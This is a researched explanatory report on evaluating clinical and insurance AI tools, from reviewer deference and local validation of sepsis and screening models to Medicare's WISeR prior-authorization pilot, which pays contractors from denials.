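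The AI should also work without seeing the reviewer's decision. Everett and colleagues found signs that physicians' answers influenced the AI's. In a sample of cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48 percent of cases when the physician answered first, but in only 3 percent when the AI answered first. Such agreement would not give an insurer independent confirmation of the reviewer's decision.

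None of these trials compared a summary with the full record. The case for requiring the record is mostly logical, since Ann's reviewer can't weigh a note she never sees. The finding that people defer more when checking is harder suggests the record should also be easy to search, with the latest therapy and nursing notes open beside the summary.

Reviewers also need enough time. The pathology experiment supports this, though it doesn't show how many minutes are enough. A fixed minimum would be easy to enforce, but reviewers could meet it by leaving a file open. A better approach is to set caseloads by testing how many errors reviewers catch at different speeds.

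The evidence that relevant expertise helps is more consistent. Experienced radiologists were better than inexperienced ones at resisting wrong suggestions, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with incorrect AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that more advanced training in breast imaging was strongly protective, though it studied only 20 residents. For Ann's case, the insurer should choose someone who knows rehabilitation after a hip fracture, rather than a licensed doctor from an unrelated specialty such as dermatology.

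The experiments did not vary what happened to a doctor who rejected the AI's advice, so they don't show how penalties for disagreement affect deference. An insurer's reviewer may worry about her productivity score or her job. Such pressure would probably make deference worse, so insurers shouldn't evaluate reviewers by how often they agree with the software or how many days of care they approve.

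Planted test cases could show whether these measures work. The insurer would take old cases in which independent clinicians agree that the patient needed care, add a plausible but wrong recommendation to deny to each, and mix them into the reviewers' normal work. It would remove them before sending any letters. The trials of wrong advice used much the same method, so it is feasible, but they didn't test whether planted cases make reviewers more careful.

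A small number of planted cases can identify reviewers who miss most errors. If each reviewer gets 20 planted errors a year, someone who catches 80 percent of errors will catch at least 12 about 99 percent of the time, while someone who catches 30 percent will do so less than 1 percent of the time. The insurer should also plant some correct denials, because a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by approving everything.

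Insurers should also track how often reviewers depart from the software, though none of these experiments tested whether tracking improves review. The rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are catching errors. In the example with 10,000 recommendations, a reviewer who catches 240 errors and changes nothing else departs from the software 2.4 percent of the time. A reviewer who overturns 240 denials at random would have the same rate but catch only about 19 errors.

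The rate at which reviewers overturn AI recommendations is more useful alongside an independent audit of those recommendations. If the audit finds that 8 percent of recommended denials are wrong and reviewers overturn only 0.5 percent of all recommended denials, they catch at most one error in sixteen.

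## Do test results predict how a tool performs with patients?

Reviewers miss many of a tool's errors, so patients depend heavily on the tool making few. Developers usually estimate a tool's error rate by testing it on old records or written cases. Some of these estimates have been badly wrong, because a hospital's patients differed from the developer's or because the test measured the wrong thing. A tool can also give good advice in tests yet make no measurable difference to patients' health.

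### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes record software for American hospitals, released a program in 2018 that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which measured the program's performance at their own hospital.

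The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those (12 percent) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total. Staff would have had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

Epic's own tests gave the model an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. This measure is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, and guessing would give 0.5. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests that ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

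*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests some reasons for the gap between test results and performance with patients. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. A test on old records would count that alert as a success even though it gave the doctor no new information. Epic had also tested the model against a definition of sepsis that wasn't based on clinical criteria.

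Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis and learns from each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. For each system, they found the cutoff score at which the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

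| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff score needed, out of 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began before the model could give a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four. At the same 60 percent catch rate, only 7 to 14 percent of the old version's alerts were correct. But if Michigan had copied Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60 percent of its cases. If the early cases count as missed, the model caught only about 42 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

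The researchers measured whether the model recognized sepsis, not whether patients received treatment sooner or survived more often. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a 2019 paper by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examines a commercial program that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Unlike the sepsis model, which did a useful task poorly, the program did its task well, but it was given the wrong task. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that the sickest patients would cost the most.

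That assumption failed because Black patients had less access to care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients'. The program learned this pattern correctly, so it gave a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

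The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so a test of those predictions would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with patients' health. When they worked with the developer to predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84 percent.

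An insurer would make the same mistake if it tested a length-of-stay model against how many days insurers paid for rather than when each patient could safely go home.

### Safety tests for language models

Developers often test medical language models on exam questions. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) reports that 60 percent of the studies it reviewed used public tests based on medical exams, while the rest used data from real hospitals. It argues that hospitals should check whether a model that scores well on a standard test also performs well on the hospital's own patients.

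Exam questions usually have one best answer, but a patient may need several things done, and a model can get most of them right while leaving out the most important. Wu and colleagues built the NOHARM benchmark to catch such errors. They started with 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, then made 10 variants of each by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. A model could lose points for recommending a harmful action or for omitting a necessary one.

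The main results cover 20 language models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. Most severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools made the fewest severe errors. Every language model did worse when the researchers changed irrelevant details.

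In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving the next infusion slowly and with extra medication.

The percentages assume that a doctor follows the advice exactly and does nothing else, so they are not rates of injury. The grading software also often counted an action as omitted when the advice only implied it. But doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases, so even the worst model was better than no advice.

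Newer models score higher, but their scores come from less reliable sources. Doximity, which sells a clinical AI tool, announced that its tool beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on NOHARM. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a benchmark from the health technology company Cortico, scored 20 models on 900 cases. A score below zero means a model did worse than it would have by treating every patient as an emergency.

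| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 73.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 71.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 69.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | −116.6 |

The top five models are too close to rank. The six best models missed 1.9 to 2.5 percent of serious cases and escalated 27 to 29 percent of harmless ones, according to Cortico. GPT-5.2 missed about as many serious cases but escalated 40 percent of harmless ones, so the main improvement has been fewer false alarms.

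Two features of this benchmark may make the models look safer than they are. Cortico set aside some cases that were harder than the ones it kept. The models gave unsafe answers in 27 percent of a sample of those cases, compared with 15 percent of the cases it kept. AI models, including some of those being ranked, also wrote the reference answers, so a mistake that the models share could count as correct.

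### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model with far more patients than any of these benchmarks. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, a yellow one for advice the clinician can ignore, and a red one for a serious concern that the clinician must read before continuing.

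*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI support tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

Patients' own reports showed less of a difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others said they weren't feeling better, a gap that could be due to chance. The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down, so some of the improvement may have come from fuller notes. The researchers worked for Penda and OpenAI, which had an interest in the result.

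A later trial measured patients' health more directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in judged each case.

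Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result suggested fewer failures with AI, though the plausible range ran from 13 fewer per 1,000 patients to one more. The adjustment mattered partly because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the AI group's patients but only 9 percent of the comparison group's.

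The trial therefore doesn't show that the tool is useless. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2 percent to 1 percent, a very large effect for advice given during one visit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in hospital stays and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

The notes improved again, but better notes did not reliably bring better health within two weeks. One reason is that about 98 percent of patients avoided treatment failure without AI, which left little room for improvement. Another is that clinicians often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about 20 percent of these cases and ignored it in 23 percent. A benchmark would have measured the quality of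 the advice but not whether clinicians followed it.

Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician, Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect. Without that diagnosis, the baby might have seemed fine for two weeks, and the trial would then have recorded no failure.

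### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that AI can work well with patients comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two.

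In a mammography screening trial, radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for standard screening. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer, so the extra detections didn't bring more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the number of readings by 44 percent, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

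Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore chose as their main outcome interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. Many are cancers that the radiologists missed or that grow quickly. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). That is about 11 fewer interval cancers among roughly 53,000 women.

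News reports described this as a 12 percent reduction, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that one radiologist with AI did no worse than two without it for most mammograms. The trial tested one AI product in one country and didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. A hospital with different equipment or less experienced radiologists might get different results.

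The Swedish program had advantages that most tools lack. The task was narrow, and screening records eventually showed which women had cancer.

### Tests on prior authorization cases

Published tests of AI on prior authorization mostly use invented patients. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulates an insurer and a hospital, with 20 software programs and a handbook of 1,290 documents. In 25 of the tasks, the AI had to act as the insurer by reading the request, finding the right coverage policy, taking the case through nurse and physician review, and issuing a decision.

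The best system, which used Claude Opus 4.6, completed 41.3 percent of its attempts at these insurer tasks. Performance fell sharply when an AI had to handle all 25 cases in one session. GPT-5.5's completion rate dropped from 32 percent to 2.7 percent, mostly because it opened many cases at once and finished few of them. When one AI played the hospital and another played the insurer, they completed none of 23 cases correctly from start to finish.

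The AI failed a task if it made the right decision but skipped a required step, so a failed task was not necessarily a wrong denial. Across all the tasks, including those for hospitals and care managers, about 35 percent of failures came from poor clinical reasoning and 13 percent from misreading a policy. Less than 1 percent came from hallucinations, so a check for made-up facts would have missed nearly all the failures.

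*HealthAdminBench* (2026) tests whether AI can use hospital and insurer websites to complete 135 tasks, including prior authorization requests and appeals. The tasks average about 13 steps. GPT-5.4 completed 82.8 percent of the steps but only 26.7 percent of whole tasks. An insurer that reports accuracy per step can therefore make a tool look much more dependable than it is.

Newer models have raised the best score for whole tasks from 36.3 to 51.9 percent, according to Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a ranking last updated in June. But the developer of those models ran the newer tests itself and gave them written guides to each website. The older Claude Opus 4.6 also went from 14.8 to 51.9 percent when it could read a page's underlying structure as well as a picture of it. Because the same model can do much better or worse depending on the setup, an insurer has to test the complete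 system it plans to use.

AI does better at writing prior authorization requests. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three language models wrote letters for 45 invented cases and earned more than 97 percent of the available points on average. The researchers found no clinical hallucinations, though the letters were weaker on administrative details. No insurer decided on the letters, so it isn't clear how many would have been approved.

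### When reviewers disagree about the right answer

Suppose three physicians review Ann's request for another week of nursing care. Two would approve it, and one thinks she can manage at home. If a test treats the majority's decision as correct, it counts a denial by the tool as an error. Ann's case would be excluded if the test used only unanimous cases, and the tool would probably look more accurate because the hard cases were gone.

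The studies handled this problem in different ways.

| Study | Who set the right answer | What happened when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Three physicians, at least two of them specialists | An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. Otherwise it dropped to a lower level. |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Two family physicians | They discussed the case, and a third decided if they still disagreed. |
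| Chen and colleagues | A person who worked through the case, checked by at least one health care worker and five of the researchers | They kept only cases in which a written policy supported every expected action. |
| Cortico | AI, with a check by clinicians still in progress | The benchmark relies on the AI's reference answer. |

Wu and colleagues' rule keeps one strict reviewer from inflating the count of severe errors, but it may also miss some real ones. The rule in χ-Bench is suited to testing whether a tool follows an insurer's policy. It can't show whether the policy is right for the patient, and it excludes the vague cases where a reviewer's judgment matters most.

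AI graders used to settle disagreements can also disagree with each other. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study in which different language models graded the same answers, with almost no agreement between their scores. AI graders can be reliable when they check answers against a detailed list. The NOHARM grader, for example, agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other.

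An insurer's past decisions are a poor substitute for expert judgment, since some of them were wrong. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) proposes training a model to predict whether an appeal should succeed under law or policy, and notes that this would need different labeling guidelines from the ones it used. For a coverage tool, the fairest approach is to report results separately for cases where qualified reviewers disagree. If they disagree about whether a patient needs more care, a confident recommendation to deny it is a warning sign, even if it matches the majority view.

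### What local checks can find

A hospital or insurer that checks a tool with its own patients and staff can learn things it could not learn from any benchmark. Regulators require only some of these checks.

| Check | How it works | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation | The organization runs the tool on its own past records. | Poor accuracy for its patients, or a cutoff that doesn't suit them |
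| Silent running | The tool works on live cases, but staff don't see the output. | Missing or late data, and more alerts than staff could handle |
| Staged release | A small group of staff uses the tool first. | Staff who ignore the advice, misunderstand it or get it too late |
| Monitoring | The organization keeps checking results after full release. | A decline after a change in patients, software or treatment |

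Local validation matters because alert cutoffs differ between health systems. A sepsis score of 20 would have set off an alert at Michigan but not at the other three systems. The organization can also use its records to check for the kind of bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

Silent running can catch problems that tests on old records miss. For example, a record may contain a blood test result that reached the doctor hours after the model would have needed it. Silent running also allows a fair comparison because nobody acts on the output. When the four health systems switched to Epic's new sepsis model, they kept the old one running in the background, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two on the same patients.

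Penda found some of the tool's most serious problems by trying it with clinicians. Penda first considered having the tool check notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it. In another early design, closing one red alert triggered a new check of half-written notes, which set off another red alert. Clinicians had to open the first version themselves and did so in only about 60 percent of visits, so Penda made the next version run automatically.

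Results may also depend on who does the checking. Penda's own team reviewed 100 uses of that first version and found no harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a similar tool, possibly the same one, in 2024. They found harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent of cases, and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. At that rate, the chance of finding no harmful advice in a sample of 100 would be less than 1 in 1,000, so the two groups were probably looking at different kinds of cases or using different standards of harm.

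Monitoring gets harder when a tool works. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never become sick enough to meet the definition of sepsis. The hospital's records would then show a false alarm even though the alert succeeded. With a coverage tool, harm can go unnoticed, because the insurer may see only that it stopped paying and never learn that the patient fell at home. In both cases, somebody has to follow up with patients or read a random sample of their records.

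### When to pause a tool

Monitoring protects patients only if a bad result leads to action. An organization should decide in advance what result will make it stop using a tool, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad month.

Suppose a hospital's local validation shows that its sepsis model catches 60 percent of cases. Staff then review the records of new sepsis patients in batches of 100, and the hospital pauses the model if it caught 45 or fewer cases in a batch. If the model still works as well as before, each batch has only about a 0.2 percent chance of triggering a pause. If its true catch rate has fallen to 40 percent, the first batch has about an 87 percent chance of triggering one.

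A hospital as busy as MetroHealth would see 100 suitable cases in about three weeks. A small hospital with five cases a month would need 20 months, which is far too long. It could pool its results with similar hospitals, or watch for earlier warning signs, such as a sudden drop in alerts, which might mean that the model had stopped receiving laboratory results. Any hospital that finds that kind of fault should pause the model immediately.

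The right threshold for pausing a tool depends on what happens while it is off. A hospital that pauses its sepsis model loses some correct alerts and needs nurses to screen patients another way, so it shouldn't pause the model over a small drop in performance that could be due to chance. An insurer that pauses a tool for recommending denials can have people review the full records. This costs the insurer more, but it puts patients at little risk as long as the insurer keeps paying for their care during the pause. Insurers can therefore pause such a tool on much weaker evidence of harm than a hospital would need to pause its sepsis model.

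## Medicare's WISeR pilot, where contractors are paid from savings

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), a federal pilot that began in January 2026, brings prior authorization to treatments in traditional Medicare that had rarely needed it. Medicare pays the companies in the pilot only when they refuse a request or a bill. They would therefore lose pay if they paused a tool for recommending denials, while an insurer that did so would lose some savings.

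### How the pilot works

CMS assigned one technology company to each of six states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington) and encourages them to use AI to review requests. The companies began taking requests on January 5, for care provided from January 15 onward, according to DLA Piper's *CMS launches WISeR Model* (2026). The pilot is due to end on December 31, 2031.

Most of the treatments are planned procedures, such as epidural steroid injections for back pain, surgery to fuse bones in the neck, and implanted nerve stimulators. The list also includes skin substitutes, materials used to cover wounds that won't heal. About 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of the treatments in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026).

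Published counts of the treatments differ. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, lists 13 services, while Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) counts 41. The shorter list groups related treatments under entries such as "electrical nerve stimulators", and the longer count probably splits these groups into individual procedures. CMS also postponed review of two services, deep brain stimulation and a procedure that relieves pressure in the lower spine. The number also varies by state. In January, skin substitutes needed review only in Ohio, Oklahoma and Texas.

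Neither Ruth nor Ann has traditional Medicare, so the pilot doesn't affect them. Their brother Frank, also invented, has traditional Medicare. He is 74 and lives in Ohio, and his doctor wants to implant a nerve stimulator to reduce his pain. The May 2026 version of CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* gives the doctor two options.

The doctor can ask the company for approval before treating Frank. The company is supposed to answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger Frank's health. If it refuses, the doctor can resubmit the request as many times as he likes and ask to speak with a clinician who knows the condition.

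Alternatively, the doctor can implant the device and the hospital can then send the bill. Medicare's regular contractor holds the payment while the company asks for Frank's records. The hospital has 45 days to send them, and the company decides within three days of receiving them. If the company refuses, the hospital has already paid for the implanted device.

The second route also affects appeals, because the company's advance refusal doesn't by itself let Frank use Medicare's formal appeals process. Somebody must first treat him, bill Medicare and have the claim denied. If no hospital will risk going unpaid, he has nothing to appeal.

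Doctors can earn an exemption from both routes if they submit at least 10 requests and the company approves 90 percent of them. Companies may set a lower threshold, and Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026) lists 80 percent for Washington.

### What one denial is worth

CMS calculates the payment for a refused request in four steps:

1. It takes the average amount that Medicare spends on the treatment in the area, leaving out the patient's share.
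2. It subtracts a discount equal to the share of claims for that treatment that regular contractors denied on medical grounds in 2025. The company gets no credit for savings that Medicare was already making.
3. It gives the company 25 percent of what remains.
4. It cuts the payment by 5 percent if the company earns 60 to 84 percent of the available quality points, and by 10 percent if it earns fewer.

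The current guide, whose payment rules CMS revised in December 2025, sets the contractors' share of savings at 25 percent. A critic of the pilot quoted by Courthouse News put it at up to 20 percent.

The table applies these steps to Frank's stimulator and to an epidural injection. It uses KFF's 2024 national average for stimulator services in place of the local average. The price of the injection and the 10 percent discount are invented.

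| | Nerve stimulator | Epidural injection |
|---|---|---|
| Average Medicare spending | $17,200 | $800 |
| After the discount | $15,480 | $720 |
| Payment for a denial, with a high quality score | $3,870 | $180 |
| With a middling score | $3,677 | $171 |
| With a low score | $3,483 | $162 |
| Payment for an approval | $0 | $0 |

The quality penalty is weak because a company in the lowest band could recover the lost money by issuing about 11 percent more denials that qualify for payment.

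The company loses the whole payment if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the company then approves it. It also loses the payment if Medicare pays the bill after a successful appeal, and CMS takes the money back if it has already paid the company.

The company might refuse Frank even if he meets Medicare's criteria. It would then keep the $3,870 if his doctor gave up, if Frank settled for painkillers, or if the doctor resubmitted after day 120, when CMS treats the request as new. The guide's wording suggests that refusing the new request could earn a second payment, although CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* provides for only one payment per patient for each service.

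CMS argues that the rule rewards companies for getting the first decision right, because they have to review every resubmission at their own expense. That expense may be small, and the argument is much stronger for cheap treatments than for expensive ones. If a second review costs $40, wrongly denying the stimulator pays a company more than approving it unless doctors get about 99 percent of such denials reversed. For the injection, the figure is 82 percent. If the second review takes $200 of clinicians' time, the figures fall to 95 percent for the stimulator and 47 percent for the injection.

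A company earns nothing when it approves a request, so its payments for denials have to cover the cost of reviewing approved requests too. At $40 a review, a company that handled only epidural requests would lose money unless it earned a payment on at least 22 percent of them, even if every doctor in the state asked only for appropriate care. Exemptions reduce this problem because the company no longer has to review requests from doctors it nearly always approves.

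Medicare's regular contractors have no such incentive, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews. Some auditors earn a share of the overpayments they recover, but they examine bills that Medicare has already paid. Medicare Advantage insurers keep all the money they save by refusing care, not just a quarter. But unlike a WISeR company, an insurer that wrongly refuses a treatment may have to pay for the complications.

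### Does clinician review solve the problem?

A licensed clinician has to review every denial and confirm that the request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. Many state laws require the same safeguard of insurers, and it has the same weakness here. The guide sets no minimum time for the review, and the experiments with doctors suggest that a clinician who sees the software's conclusion first will miss many of its mistakes.

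WISeR's payment rule is another reason for doubt, because the clinician works for a company whose income depends on denials. Nebraska forbids a similar payment arrangement for insurers' review agents.

CMS audits decisions, and it can lower a company's quality score, withhold payment, or remove the company from the pilot. A company that expected CMS to catch its wrongful denials would have a strong reason to avoid them, so the deterrent effect depends largely on how many decisions CMS checks and how quickly it acts.

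### What the released records show

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that EFF published in September. More records followed on October 27, including letters CMS sent to four of the companies between January and March. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports their contents.

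| Company and state | Problem that CMS raised | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. | It took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes. |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to providers or patients. | It blamed technical problems and a late start, and said it was meeting deadlines by February 28. |
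| Virtix Health, Washington | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and CMS saw "denial patterns that raise questions". | None in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal was still not working on February 5, a month after it was due to open. | None in the release |
| Cohere Health, Texas | No letter in the release | None in the release |
| Humata Health, Oklahoma | No letter in the release | None in the release |

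CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer in February and warned that it would withhold payments if the company missed more deadlines. In the summer it also required a plan from Virtix, which had failed to answer requests within 72 hours. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, written by a critic of the pilot, called the Virtix letter CMS's first acknowledgment of failure. Records released later show that CMS had been privately warning companies since the winter.

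The September records include a request that, according to EFF, went unanswered for 83 days. They also show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These totals don't show how many refusals were wrong. CMS chose these treatments because it suspected overuse, and some doctors probably sent incomplete requests because the system was new to them. But CMS, which had access to the cases, also questioned Virtix's denials.

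The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) summarizes figures from Texas reported by The Washington Post. About 62 percent of requests were approved at first, and the share rose to 84 percent after physicians reviewed the rest. The physicians approved about 58 percent of the cases that reached them. This might mean the first check was too strict, or that it worked like an approve-only system and passed unclear cases to a person. The figures cover a short period in one state.

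In Washington State, the hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April, and Senator Cantwell, a Democrat who wants to repeal the pilot, released the results. The hospitals reported that procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight. Cantwell's report sometimes describes these figures as the time to complete a procedure and sometimes as the time to get approval, so the exact delay is unclear. Hospitals also lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure, which gives them a reason to stress the pilot's faults. But the University of Washington's medical system separately reported waiting 15 to 20 days for answers that were due in three days, and letters from CMS confirm serious delays elsewhere.

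Cantwell's report also describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman whose doctor recommended an epidural injection for severe back pain. Virtix refused it on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request. While he waited, he couldn't drive or leave the house. Under the payment rule, Virtix should have earned nothing from that refusal, but Edgerly still spent those weeks in pain.

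### How much less care patients received

The first study of the pilot's effects appeared in the medical journal JAMA on October 26. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country, using a large set of electronic health records from January 2024 to June 2026. Doctors in the pilot states gave 15 percent fewer epidural injections than trends elsewhere would predict, according to Brown University, and used the other targeted treatments nearly 20 percent less.

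Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the changes before statistical adjustment.

| Treatments | Change in pilot states | Change in other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other treatments in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
| Treatments planned for the pilot but postponed | −2% | +5% |

The researchers found no significant difference for the postponed treatments. This makes it more likely that the pilot caused the other declines, because a general drop in such care would probably have affected the postponed treatments too. The evidence on injections depends heavily on the comparison with other states. Injection use fell by only 7 percent in the pilot states, and most of the gap comes from growth elsewhere, which the pilot states might not have seen even without the pilot.

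The effect on Medicare patients could be larger than the study's figures. Levin-Scherz notes that the records include people without Medicare. If half the injections went to people outside the pilot, and their care didn't change, a 15 percent overall drop in injections would mean a 30 percent drop among people in the pilot.

The gap between the two groups of states narrowed after the first three months. Some patients may have had their delayed injections in the spring, and doctors may have learned how to write requests that win approval. Barnett suggested doctors were adapting quickly, and questioned whether the extra work was worthwhile if it barely changed who gets care.

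Neprash acknowledged that the study can't show whether the care patients went without was wasteful or needed. Levin-Scherz calls all the treatments low-value, though he accepts that some patients might benefit. That label fits some treatments better than others. The list in Cantwell's report includes nerve stimulators for epilepsy that other treatments haven't controlled, and devices that help people with spinal cord injuries breathe.

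CMS plans to monitor hospitalizations, deaths and other outcomes, according to Federal Budget IQ's *WISeR Medicare Decision Technology Kicks Off*. These measures could reveal serious harm, but they would miss most of what happened to Edgerly. A person who can't leave the house because of back pain may never go to a hospital. CMS would also need to ask patients about their pain and whether they can walk, and check whether they started taking opioids.

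### AI, prior authorization or a rushed launch?

Many of the best-documented problems came from the launch. CMS started the pilot about six months after announcing it. About a month before the start, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, warned that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. It told CMS that it planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, calling this "the only path available". If the company followed that plan, AI could not have refused care in Ohio in the first weeks. But doctors there later complained of patients crying in pain while they waited for answers. Missing letters and broken portals would have delayed care even without AI.

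CMS's action against Virtix was also about missed deadlines, not the accuracy of its AI (Parker Poe, *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews*, 2026).

Other burdens come with any prior authorization. Tahir describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who drives two and a half hours each way for epidural injections. On one trip he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to return a month or so later for the injection, for a total of 10 hours of driving. A human reviewer could have caused the same extra trip. Prior authorization without AI can also cause the fall in treatments, because some doctors stop requesting approval when it takes more work.

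Much less is known about the AI. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the software's accuracy, bias or hallucinations, but its description of the released records mentions no results from them. Virtix's high denial rate could come from faulty software, strict clinicians, poor requests or the payment rule, and the published totals don't separate these causes.

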